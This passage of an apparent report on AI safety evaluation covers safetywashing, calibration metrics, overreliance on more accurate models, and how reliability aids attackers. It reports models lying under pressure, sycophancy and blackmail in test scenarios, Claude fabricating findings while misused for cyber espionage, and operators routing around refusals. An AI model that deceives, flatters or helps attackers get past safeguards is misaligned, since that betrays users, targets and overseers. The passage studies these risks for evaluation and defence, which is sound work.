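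Some of these gaps are understandable, because developers write a system card before or at a model's release, while effects on jobs and relationships appear later and depend on many companies' products. No test of a single model could predict those effects well. But developers have records of how people used the previous model, and could use them to report how often users showed signs of dependence or which kinds of work they handed over to it.

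## Safety benchmarks that improve as models become more capable

A score on a safety benchmark can rise because a developer worked on the property it tests, or because the new model knows more and reasons better. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two causes in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting a general gain in capability as progress on safety. The models they studied date from 2023 and early 2024 and are far weaker than today's, but later work on the question still starts from their study.

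### Ranking the same models twice

They first ran 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with more widely spread scores wouldn't count for more.

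Principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. This combination, the first principal component, gives each model a single number:

capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

where each *z* is the model's rescaled result on one benchmark and each *w* is that benchmark's weight. The tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B got −7.56, for example, and Mixtral 8x22B got 4.85. The component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the rest.

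Ren and colleagues next ran the models on safety benchmarks, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, which compares only the order in which the two scores rank the models. It is 100% if the orders are the same, −100% if they are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and they treated anything below 40% as low.

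| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | Resisting attempts to get harmful answers | −28.4% to −42.8% |
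| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −81.1% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −86.0% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system.

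The benchmarks at the top and bottom of the table match the two kinds of harm fairly well. ETHICS and TruthfulQA count mistakes, and more capable models make fewer of them. WMDP counts correct answers as dangerous, so the same progress lowers its safety score. Ren and colleagues conclude that more capable AI is not necessarily safer.

Ren and colleagues found it hard to guess in advance which tests would follow capability. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) has ambiguous questions, where the passage does not give the answer, and disambiguated ones, where it does. The correlation with capability was −37.3% for the ambiguous questions and 76.8% for the disambiguated ones. BBQ's creators included the disambiguated questions only for contrast, yet Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety metric for its Gemma models. Ren and colleagues suggest that companies present measures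 of capability as measures of safety for public relations, and that researchers do so to win grants. They also think that people tend to accept work as safety research because a safety team produced it.

### How the Brier score rewards accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is correct on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Calibration matters for safety because people can check the doubtful answers. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. Lower is better. For the model's chosen answer, it splits into two parts:

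Brier score = average of (*a* − *c*)² + average of *a*(1 − *a*)

where *c* is the model's confidence and *a* is the share of answers at that confidence that are right. The first part is calibration error. The second, called refinement, shrinks as a model becomes highly accurate, whatever confidence it states.

Suppose one model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time, while another is always certain and is right 90% of the time. Their Brier scores are

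first model: (0.6 − 0.6)² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

second model: (0.9 − 1)² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10

The second model scores better, even though the first is perfectly calibrated and the second gives no warning about the 10% of its answers that are wrong.

Ren and colleagues found the same effect in real models. On MMLU, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score but only 20.1% for root mean square calibration error, which is the square root of the Brier score's first part. For image classifiers, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%. The Brier score is still useful for comparing two calibration techniques on one model, where accuracy may hardly change, but when it is used to compare different models, it mostly measures accuracy.

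### What follows from a high correlation

A high correlation with capability suggests that a property may improve without special effort, so safety researchers could spend their time on problems that persist as models grow. The property can still be important, because a nurse who asks about a child's drug dose needs a correct answer whether the improvement came from a safety team or from a larger training run.

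Developers who can afford the most computing power may also do the most safety training, so the correlation between capability and safety scores may reflect that training rather than capability itself. As a partial check, TruthfulQA scores still had a 69.7% correlation with capability among 27 base models, which have not yet been tuned for chat, so chat training cannot be the whole explanation. A rank correlation also doesn't measure how much a score improves, so a property could rise reliably with capability and still be much too low.

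A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues point out. A benchmark that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero. Their estimate that around half of safety benchmarks closely follow capability also depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. They included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because its creators hoped it would help researchers study how to supervise superhuman systems, but a science exam would be expected to measure capability.

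The WMDP result is the least surprising. WMDP tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security, which would normally correlate strongly with general knowledge. Its scale is reversed so that less knowledge counts as safer, which makes the correlation strongly negative. The correlation would have been weaker if some developers had removed hazardous knowledge from their most capable models, so its strength suggests that little such removal had happened by early 2024.

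Like other multiple-choice tests, WMDP covers only part of what an attacker would need, and refusals can distort its results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions. They scored each refusal as a wrong answer, so the model could not have scored above 33.4%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. On a reversed scale, the model would appear to lack almost all of the knowledge tested. Testers avoid this mistake by using a helpful-only version of the model.

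Anyone could download the weights of all 26 chat models in the original study. Users can remove refusal training from such models, so leaving safeguards out of the measurement was more reasonable than it would be for a model that people can reach only through a company's filters.

### An average that hides a hazard

Combining tests with opposite trends into one score creates a practical problem. Suppose a safety score averages three tests, all scaled so that higher means safer. One of them, hazard suppression, is 100 minus the percentage of hazardous-knowledge questions the model answers correctly.

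| | Truthfulness | Ethics | Hazard suppression | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 65 | 70 | 65 |
| Model B | 85 | 88 | 40 | 71 |

Model B has the better average, but it answers 60% of the hazardous questions correctly, compared with 30% for model A. A buyer who wanted a tutor might be right to prefer B, but a government worried about weapons would want to know that B's hazardous score is twice A's.

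The ranking also depends on the weights. If hazard suppression counts *w* times as much as each of the other tests, the two models tie when

60 + 65 + 70*w* = 85 + 88 + 40*w*

which gives *w* = 1.6. With any greater weight on the hazard, A comes out ahead. A plain average settles this question without anyone having argued for the answer.

Few benchmarks offer a basis for choosing weights. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of responses that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

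Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard reports one mean score across five benchmarks, four of which test whether models refuse harmful requests. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined its results in June 2026 in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. Three of the four refusal benchmarks were saturated, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. Only the fourth, HarmBench, still distinguished between models, with an average pass rate of 67%.

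They then tested whether HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse, using item response theory, which predicts whether a model will pass an item from the model's ability and the item's difficulty. If refusal is a single tendency, one ability per model should predict the results about as well as several. But on held-out results, the best version with one ability had an error of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for a version with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text.

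Copyright was the clearest outlier, probably because reproducing a song or a book depends mostly on what the model memorised. A model that had memorised nothing would pass the 100 copyright items even if it had no inclination to refuse, so its score would partly reflect ignorance as well as good conduct. The finding rests on 81 models and two AI judges' verdicts, but estimating separate abilities for direct and longer requests still gave better predictions after Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items.

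### Newer models and agents

The study by Desai and colleagues comes closest to a replication. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of the benchmarks, grouping them by the concept each claims to measure and comparing how they ranked the models. Rankings from tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with those from capability tests than with those from other safety tests. The difference was small, at 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation with capability was strong but negative for privacy and for unsafe behaviour, which includes WMDP and a sycophancy test. The study therefore found links with capability in both directions, as in the 2024 pattern.

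They also split the models into those released before October 2024 and those released later. Eight of their nine main results held in both groups, and the pull towards capability was slightly stronger among the newer models, at 0.06. The set includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V4-flash, but no models from the GPT-6 or Claude Fable generation. The pattern that Ren and colleagues found also holds in models newer than the ones they tested, but its strength in the most capable current models is unknown.

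A wrong answer on BBQ can reflect either bias or poor reasoning. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell, but a biased model or one that reasons badly might answer "John". Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests.

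Their study also suggests another explanation for some of these correlations. Benchmarks that use an AI judge to grade free-form answers resembled one another much more than benchmarks on the same subject did. TruthfulQA may resemble a capability test partly because both use multiple-choice questions. Format cannot be the whole explanation, since the ambiguous BBQ questions are multiple-choice but correlated negatively with capability in 2024, while MT-Bench uses free-form conversation and had a high correlation. Still, a researcher who finds that a safety test correlates with capability should check whether the correlation persists when the format changes.

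The link between safety scores and general capability is much weaker for agents. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Models' R-Judge results had a correlation of 0.71 with their MMLU scores when accuracy on safe and unsafe records was averaged, but 0.16 when only safe records were counted. On R-Judge's official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.690 and beat five of the 21 models with valid results.

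Another of the four, AgentHarm, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models in the study, had the best AgentHarm safety score among the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks. It may have refused more often or been worse at carrying out the tasks. A buyer who chose it for its safety score would need to know which, because better tools could enable it to complete tasks it had previously failed.

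Wang and colleagues also tested whether models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Among the first 21 models, more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. The correlation was weaker across 40 models, at −0.16, but the data are too noisy to show that it really changed. Two of the safety benchmarks also appeared to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18. A company that compares its new model with a handful of predecessors therefore has too little data to tell whether a safety score correlates with capability.

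Models with similar scores on knowledge tests also differed in safety across developers, which suggests that training choices matter. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than growth in general capability would predict. Many safety scores rise with capability, but capability does not determine all of them.

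### Measuring safety apart from capability

Ren and colleagues recommend that people who publish a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that designers look for safety properties that do not improve with capability alone. They also say developers should claim a safety improvement only for progress beyond what greater capability brings, and should not support such claims with benchmarks that correlate closely with capability.

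Ren and colleagues doubt that instructions on how to use a benchmark will be enough. Research on how well image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures once had metrics that controlled for capability, but later work returned to metrics that did not. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer metrics with the control built in, such as calibration error without the refinement term.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separate accuracy, which is whether a model's beliefs are correct, from honesty, which is whether it states what it believes. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that leading models often lied under pressure. A test that only marked answers right or wrong would have shown the gain in accuracy but not the lack of improvement in honesty.

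Other researchers have adopted the method. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used the original data and code to select nine benchmarks it calls "safetywashing-proof". Wang and colleagues controlled for capability statistically by predicting each model's safety rank from its capability rank and analysing the residuals. AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test still correlated at 0.72 after this adjustment, as expected, since both measure compliance with harmful requests. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring uplift on malicious tasks instead.

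Product announcements show less sign of change. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias benchmark in recent commercial releases, two years after Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for relying on part of it. Benchmark designers have also been slow to change. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only about half of the articles discussed whether the benchmark measured what it claimed to. *Between Rigor and Reality* (November 2026) still lists this omission among the known shortcomings of safety benchmarks.

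Controlling for capability helps measure research progress, but a user choosing a model may care more about its absolute score. Suppose models of a certain size typically score 52 on truthfulness and one of them scores 60, while larger models typically score 80 and one of them scores 85. The smaller model is 8 points above the typical score for its size and the larger one only 5, so the smaller model's developer may have found the better technique. The larger model is still the better choice for a user who needs true answers.

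For hazards, the adjusted score can be falsely reassuring. A new model might have less knowledge of weapons than its general ability would predict and still have more than any earlier model. Its developer could fairly claim progress in suppressing dangerous knowledge, but an attacker would benefit from all the knowledge that remained.

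## When fewer errors lead to more harm

Fewer errors can lead to more harm in two ways. People may trust the better system and stop checking it, so more of its mistakes go uncaught and cause harm from failure. Or the mistakes may have been hindering an attacker who uses the system, so fixing them increases harm from success.

### Fewer errors, less checking

Overreliance means accepting a system's output without the checking that its remaining errors call for. The GPT-4 system card and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) both warn that more truthful models can encourage it, because users who find a model truthful on subjects they know start to trust it on subjects they don't. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding invented facts in open-ended answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) extends the argument to published accuracy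 figures, which people may take as an assurance about a particular answer.

A simple formula shows what has to happen for harm to rise:

expected harm from errors = uses × error rate × share unchecked × average severity

It assumes that a check catches every error. Suppose an old system is wrong 10% of the time and its users check 90% of its outputs, while a new one is wrong 2% of the time and its users check only 20%. The uncaught errors per use are

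old system: 0.10 × 0.10 = 1.0%

new system: 0.02 × 0.80 = 1.6%

The error rate has fallen by 80%, but 60% more errors go uncaught, even with no growth in use. This result depends heavily on how much checking declines.

| System | Error rate | Outputs checked | Uncaught errors per 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10% | 90% | 10 |
| New, checking unchanged | 2% | 90% | 2 |
| New, half checked | 2% | 50% | 10 |
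| New, few checked | 2% | 20% | 16 |
| New, none checked | 2% | 0% | 20 |

The argument from reliance therefore runs as follows:

1. The system makes fewer errors per use.
2. People learn this and check less.
3. Their checks had been catching most of the errors.
4. The share of errors that get past them grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls.
5. The remaining errors are about as harmful as the old ones.
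6. So each use does more harm on average.

The fourth premise is the hardest to satisfy. When errors fall fivefold, the unchecked share of outputs has to grow more than fivefold for harm per use to rise, and it can't exceed 100%. If people had been checking less than 80% of outputs, the new system would be safer per use even if they stopped checking altogether.

Harm can also rise through volume alone. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a hypothetical agency that reviews applications. AI helps applicants submit three times as many, and better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half (3 × ½ = 1.5). This calculation assumes that the extra applications are as likely to be harmful as the old ones. The net harm also depends on what the extra uses replace. For example, a chatbot that answers ten times as many questions may be replacing worse advice.

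### Why people might stop checking

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a worker who reviews an AI's output:

final error rate = *p* × (1 − *q*)

where *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong and *q* is the chance that the worker then catches the mistake, which depends on effort. If the employer pays only for correct results, checking earns the worker something only when the AI was wrong. Suppose a check takes a dollar's worth of effort and always works. The bonus for a correct result has to be at least 1/*p* dollars to make checking worthwhile, which is $10 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $50 at 2% and $1,000 at 0.1%. The paper proves that, under this kind of pay, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI improves.

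Checking less can be sensible when a system makes fewer errors. If an uncaught error costs $20, a $1 check saves an average of $2 at a 10% error rate, but only 40 cents at 2%. A person who pays for the errors should therefore check everything at the higher rate and nothing at the lower one. Uncaught errors would rise from zero to 2% of uses, but the average cost of checks and errors would fall from $1 to 40 cents per use. Checking less becomes a problem when the errors harm someone else, such as a patient whose busy doctor skips the check.

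People also act on their beliefs about a system, and those beliefs may be wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that whether a better AI improves joint results depends on how workers' misperceptions of it affect where they put their effort. The checks people still make may also work less well as errors become rarer, because human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets, as *Flow-by-Flow* points out.

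### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

The best-known experiment on this problem used older predictive algorithms. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters for *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* and asked them to choose which applicants for a software job to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He built the 44 applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew which choices were correct.

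He randomly assigned the recruiters to receive perfect predictions, an AI that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75%, or no AI. He told them how accurate their AI was and let them practise on the first 12 applications. Parts of each application were hidden behind buttons, so he could use clicks to measure effort.

Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate AI, followed its advice less often and judged applicants more accurately. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of this advantage. Dell'Acqua found a statistically significant difference in accuracy between the two groups on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but did not find one on a simple count of right and wrong decisions.

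Both groups did better on average than recruiters with no AI. Popular accounts have missed this. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes the claim in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". Recruiters with perfect predictions did best, although they sometimes overruled those predictions.

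Dell'Acqua also offers a model of why a better AI might be a worse partner. The AI's signal leaves a recruiter with some probability *P* that a candidate is good. She can look carefully, at a cost *C*, and always decide correctly, or she can go along with the AI. She looks only if

*C* ≤ *P* ≤ 1 − *C*

If *C* is 0.1, she looks when she is between 10% and 90% sure that the candidate is good. A useless AI leaves her unsure, so she always looks and is always right. A perfect AI is always right, so she doesn't need to look. Between these extremes, a more precise AI makes her confident more often, so she looks less often and is sometimes wrong. Joint accuracy therefore falls and then rises as the AI improves.

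Dell'Acqua assumed for simplicity that a careful recruiter is never wrong, and the left side of the U depends on that assumption. In the experiment, recruiters' accuracy was lowest without AI, rose with the 75% accurate AI, dipped with the 85% accurate AI and was highest with perfect predictions. The dip is the experiment's only evidence that a more accurate AI can lead to less accurate decisions.

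### Tests with language models

Most experiments with language models test only how people respond to wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted serious mistakes into the other group's. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The group with flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so the course had evidently not taught them to catch every mistake.

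The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions marked as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI.

Tools meant to help people check AI answers can have mixed effects. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged whether AI-generated answers were true. Explanations written by a language model helped them work more efficiently without making them less accurate overall. But the explanations also made participants rely more on the AI, and this greater reliance was associated with poorer detection of its errors.

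Other results are more reassuring. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which the model had low confidence. One form of help, apparently a display of the model's two leading answers, raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, this help did no detectable harm (accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant). Showing people the model's output directly was riskier, because they then adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

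*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for overreliance in real consultations and found no sign of it. If doctors had been copying the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors without it, but a classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence that the doctors would have noticed a mistake, because the analysis did not test how doctors responded to planted errors.

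None of these studies compares a more reliable language model with a less reliable one, a comparison needed to support the argument's second premise. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did vary reliability in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five had failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded.

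The average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five, so people did rely more on a tool that made fewer mistakes. But somebody who took the demonstrations at face value and cared only about the average payoff would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids rose by 6 cents from the worst tool to the best, compared with the 20 cents this simple calculation predicts. Participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their skill. A bid also measures willingness to use a tool, not willingness to leave it unchecked. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that people overreact to improvements.

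*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they did it at least some of the time. That figure can't go into the formula, because "some of the time" might mean every second answer or every fiftieth, and people may overstate how often they check. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people answering medical questions checked facts significantly less when they had AI, and did worse.

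*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes a survey in which ChatGPT users' trust was well calibrated to its errors, and those who had seen more misleading content checked its answers more. This is sensible, and it also supports the second premise, since people who see fewer errors would then check less.

### How much protection was there to lose?

If the level of checking stays the same, or nobody was checking to begin with, a fivefold fall in errors means a fivefold fall in harm per use. The same is roughly true if people check diligently but badly. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors among an AI system's judgements of teaching videos and had experts review the judgements. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct judgements.

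With an imperfect check, the share of errors that get through is

share missed = 1 − (share checked × catch rate)

Applying the 44% catch rate to the earlier example, with the same collapse in checking from 90% to 20%, gives

old system: 0.10 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.44) ≈ 6.0%

new system: 0.02 × (1 − 0.20 × 0.44) ≈ 1.8%

Uncaught errors now fall by more than two-thirds. The paradox needs checkers who were good at their job before the AI improved.

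A study of radiologists illustrates the same point, although Dratsch and colleagues meant it as a warning. As *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, they had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

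These are alarming results for anyone with a mammogram on which the AI is wrong. But if the AI's error rate fell from 30% to 6% and the inexperienced readers responded to good and bad suggestions as before, their overall accuracy would rise:

at 30% wrong: 0.70 × 0.797 + 0.30 × 0.198 ≈ 62%

at 6% wrong: 0.94 × 0.797 + 0.06 × 0.198 ≈ 76%

Even if the less experienced readers then got every wrongly labelled mammogram wrong, they would still read about 75% of all the mammograms correctly. They had been catching so few errors that becoming less vigilant would make little difference. A drop in vigilance would matter more among the very experienced readers, who had been catching more.

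People can also do harm by trusting a good system too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group, so the physicians who had it would probably have done better on those cases by following it more often.

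The argument from reliance is therefore strongest where skilled people now catch most errors, checking takes real effort, and other people are harmed if it stops. A hospital pharmacist who reviews AI-drafted prescriptions fits this description better than a student asking a chatbot about history. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. Long reliance may also erode the skill needed to check.

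### When the attacker is the one let down

An unreliable model is a nuisance to everyone who uses it, including criminals. This matters most for long tasks. If a task has *n* steps, each step has the same chance *e* of going wrong, and one mistake ruins the whole thing, then

chance of success = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

For 50 steps, the chances are

at 2% error per step: 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

at 0.5% error per step: 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

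An improvement from 98% to 99.5% accuracy looks tiny on a test of single steps, but it more than doubles the chance of completing a long enough task. The increase is the same whether an engineer is using the system to repair a hospital's software or a criminal is using it to attack that software.

The formula is crude because it treats errors as independent and final. Agents can notice and repair mistakes. An agent that repaired three-quarters of its errors would reduce a 2% error rate to an effective 0.5% and finish the task 78% of the time. Errors also cluster, since one misunderstanding can spoil many steps. An attacker can also try again, and three independent attempts, each with a 36% chance of success, give about a 74% chance of at least one success. Unreliability may therefore slow an attacker down and raise the risk of detection without preventing the attack.

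Better reliability increases this kind of harm only if three other conditions hold. The model's errors must be the main thing holding attackers back, rather than the target's defences or a lack of access. The improvement must carry over from ordinary work to harmful work, which is likely for skills such as programming. And the model's safeguards must not improve enough to cancel the gain.

### The 2025 espionage campaign and its successors

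In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its coding agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. It estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that outside researchers doubted that estimate.

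Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to verify its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks. A hallucination benchmark would count these errors as faults, but here they gave the targets some protection. It is hard to tell how much, because the targets' own defences and Anthropic's ban on the accounts also limited the damage.

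*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The methods used in the espionage campaign had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One French-speaking activist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets.

The attackers had also found ways to work around the errors. In one operation, a workflow re-tested the agents' findings and reported only those it could confirm. Anthropic doesn't give a fabrication rate for either period, so it is unclear whether the models fabricated less or the attackers caught more of the fabrications. This kind of work is easy to check automatically because a stolen password either works or doesn't. A nurse has no equally quick way to test a drug dose, so the same error rate may do more to endanger a patient than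 to protect a hacker's victims.

People still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and in several of the most serious cases a human directed every step. The extent of the damage therefore depended on more than whether an agent could finish a long task alone. The evidence of what the newest models can do is stronger. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, so long chains of steps no longer reliably stop such models, at least when nobody is defending the network.

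AISI had switched the models' safeguards off, and safeguards are the main reason why a more reliable model might still do less harm. Take the jailbreak tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of cyber requests and GPT-6 Astra 8.5%. If these rates are combined with the invented success rates for a 50-step task, the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards and also succeeds is

older model: 0.41 × 0.36 ≈ 15%

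newer model: 0.085 × 0.78 ≈ 7%

Here better refusals outweigh better execution. The balance would shift if attackers could retry cheaply or break the task into requests that look harmless.

Anthropic's experience is consistent with the hopeful case. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and all the cyber cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out in June 2026 and were available for less than half of the period, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects. Refusals can also change an operation without ending it. When Claude refused to name real people as militants for a pro-Russian propaganda campaign in the Central African Republic, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

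### Measurements that would decide between the cases

A system's error rate alone is not enough to tell whether the system has become safer or its users have stopped checking its outputs. A hospital that replaces its AI model could find out by also recording, before and after the change, how many outputs staff use, what share they check, and what share of deliberately planted errors they catch. It would have to remove the planted errors before they reached a patient. If uncaught errors per month fall, the better model has reduced this kind of harm, even if staff check less. If they rise, the hospital should look at whether staff have become less vigilant or are using the model more, because reminders and easier checking might fix the first problem but would do little about the second.

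For attacks, the useful figure is how often a model completes an entire harmful task, known as end-to-end success. Testers would need to measure it against a defended target, with safeguards on and with them off, and report the cost of each success. If success rises with safeguards off but stays low with them on, the safeguards are still working as the model improves. Attackers are benefiting from the model's greater reliability if both rates rise. Threat reports could also include how many of an AI's claimed findings turned out to be false, which would show whether false findings are still the obstacle to attackers that Anthropic described in 2025.

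## Harm with no error and no wrongdoer

An AI system can leave people worse off even when it works and its user is content or at least acting lawfully. A safety team then has no error to fix and no attacker to block. One form of this is Hoffmann's integration harm, where a working system does damage in an unsuitable setting. Persuasion, flattery and the loss of human skill can do harm even in the setting a product's makers intended.

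### Chatbots that change minds

A political campaign that pays for a persuasive chatbot gets what it wants when voters change their minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how well 19 models could persuade people on 707 political issues, in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again.

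persuasive effect = average final rating after a persuasive chat − average final rating in a control group

A tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 1.6 points. Post-training, the tuning that follows a model's initial training on text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. A model instructed to focus on facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one instructed simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

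Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9. A campaign could therefore use such a model instead of a leading developer's product and avoid that product's safeguards.

About 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The more persuasive version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 12.5 percentage points less often than the other. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, a conversation contained 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages for all conversations were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation was therefore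 roughly

most persuasive: 22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6

average: 5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9

This complicates the division between failure and success, because the campaign got its result from a system that made more mistakes. But the mistakes don't seem to have made the system more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of saying a lot, so a developer who fixed it might still have an equally persuasive chatbot.

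Fact-checking would identify voters whom a chatbot had misinformed, but not a voter to whom it had given a flood of true facts favoring one side. That voter may have nothing to complain about, since changing your mind on good evidence is a benefit. The greater worry is that the side with the better AI could win even when the other side has the stronger case.

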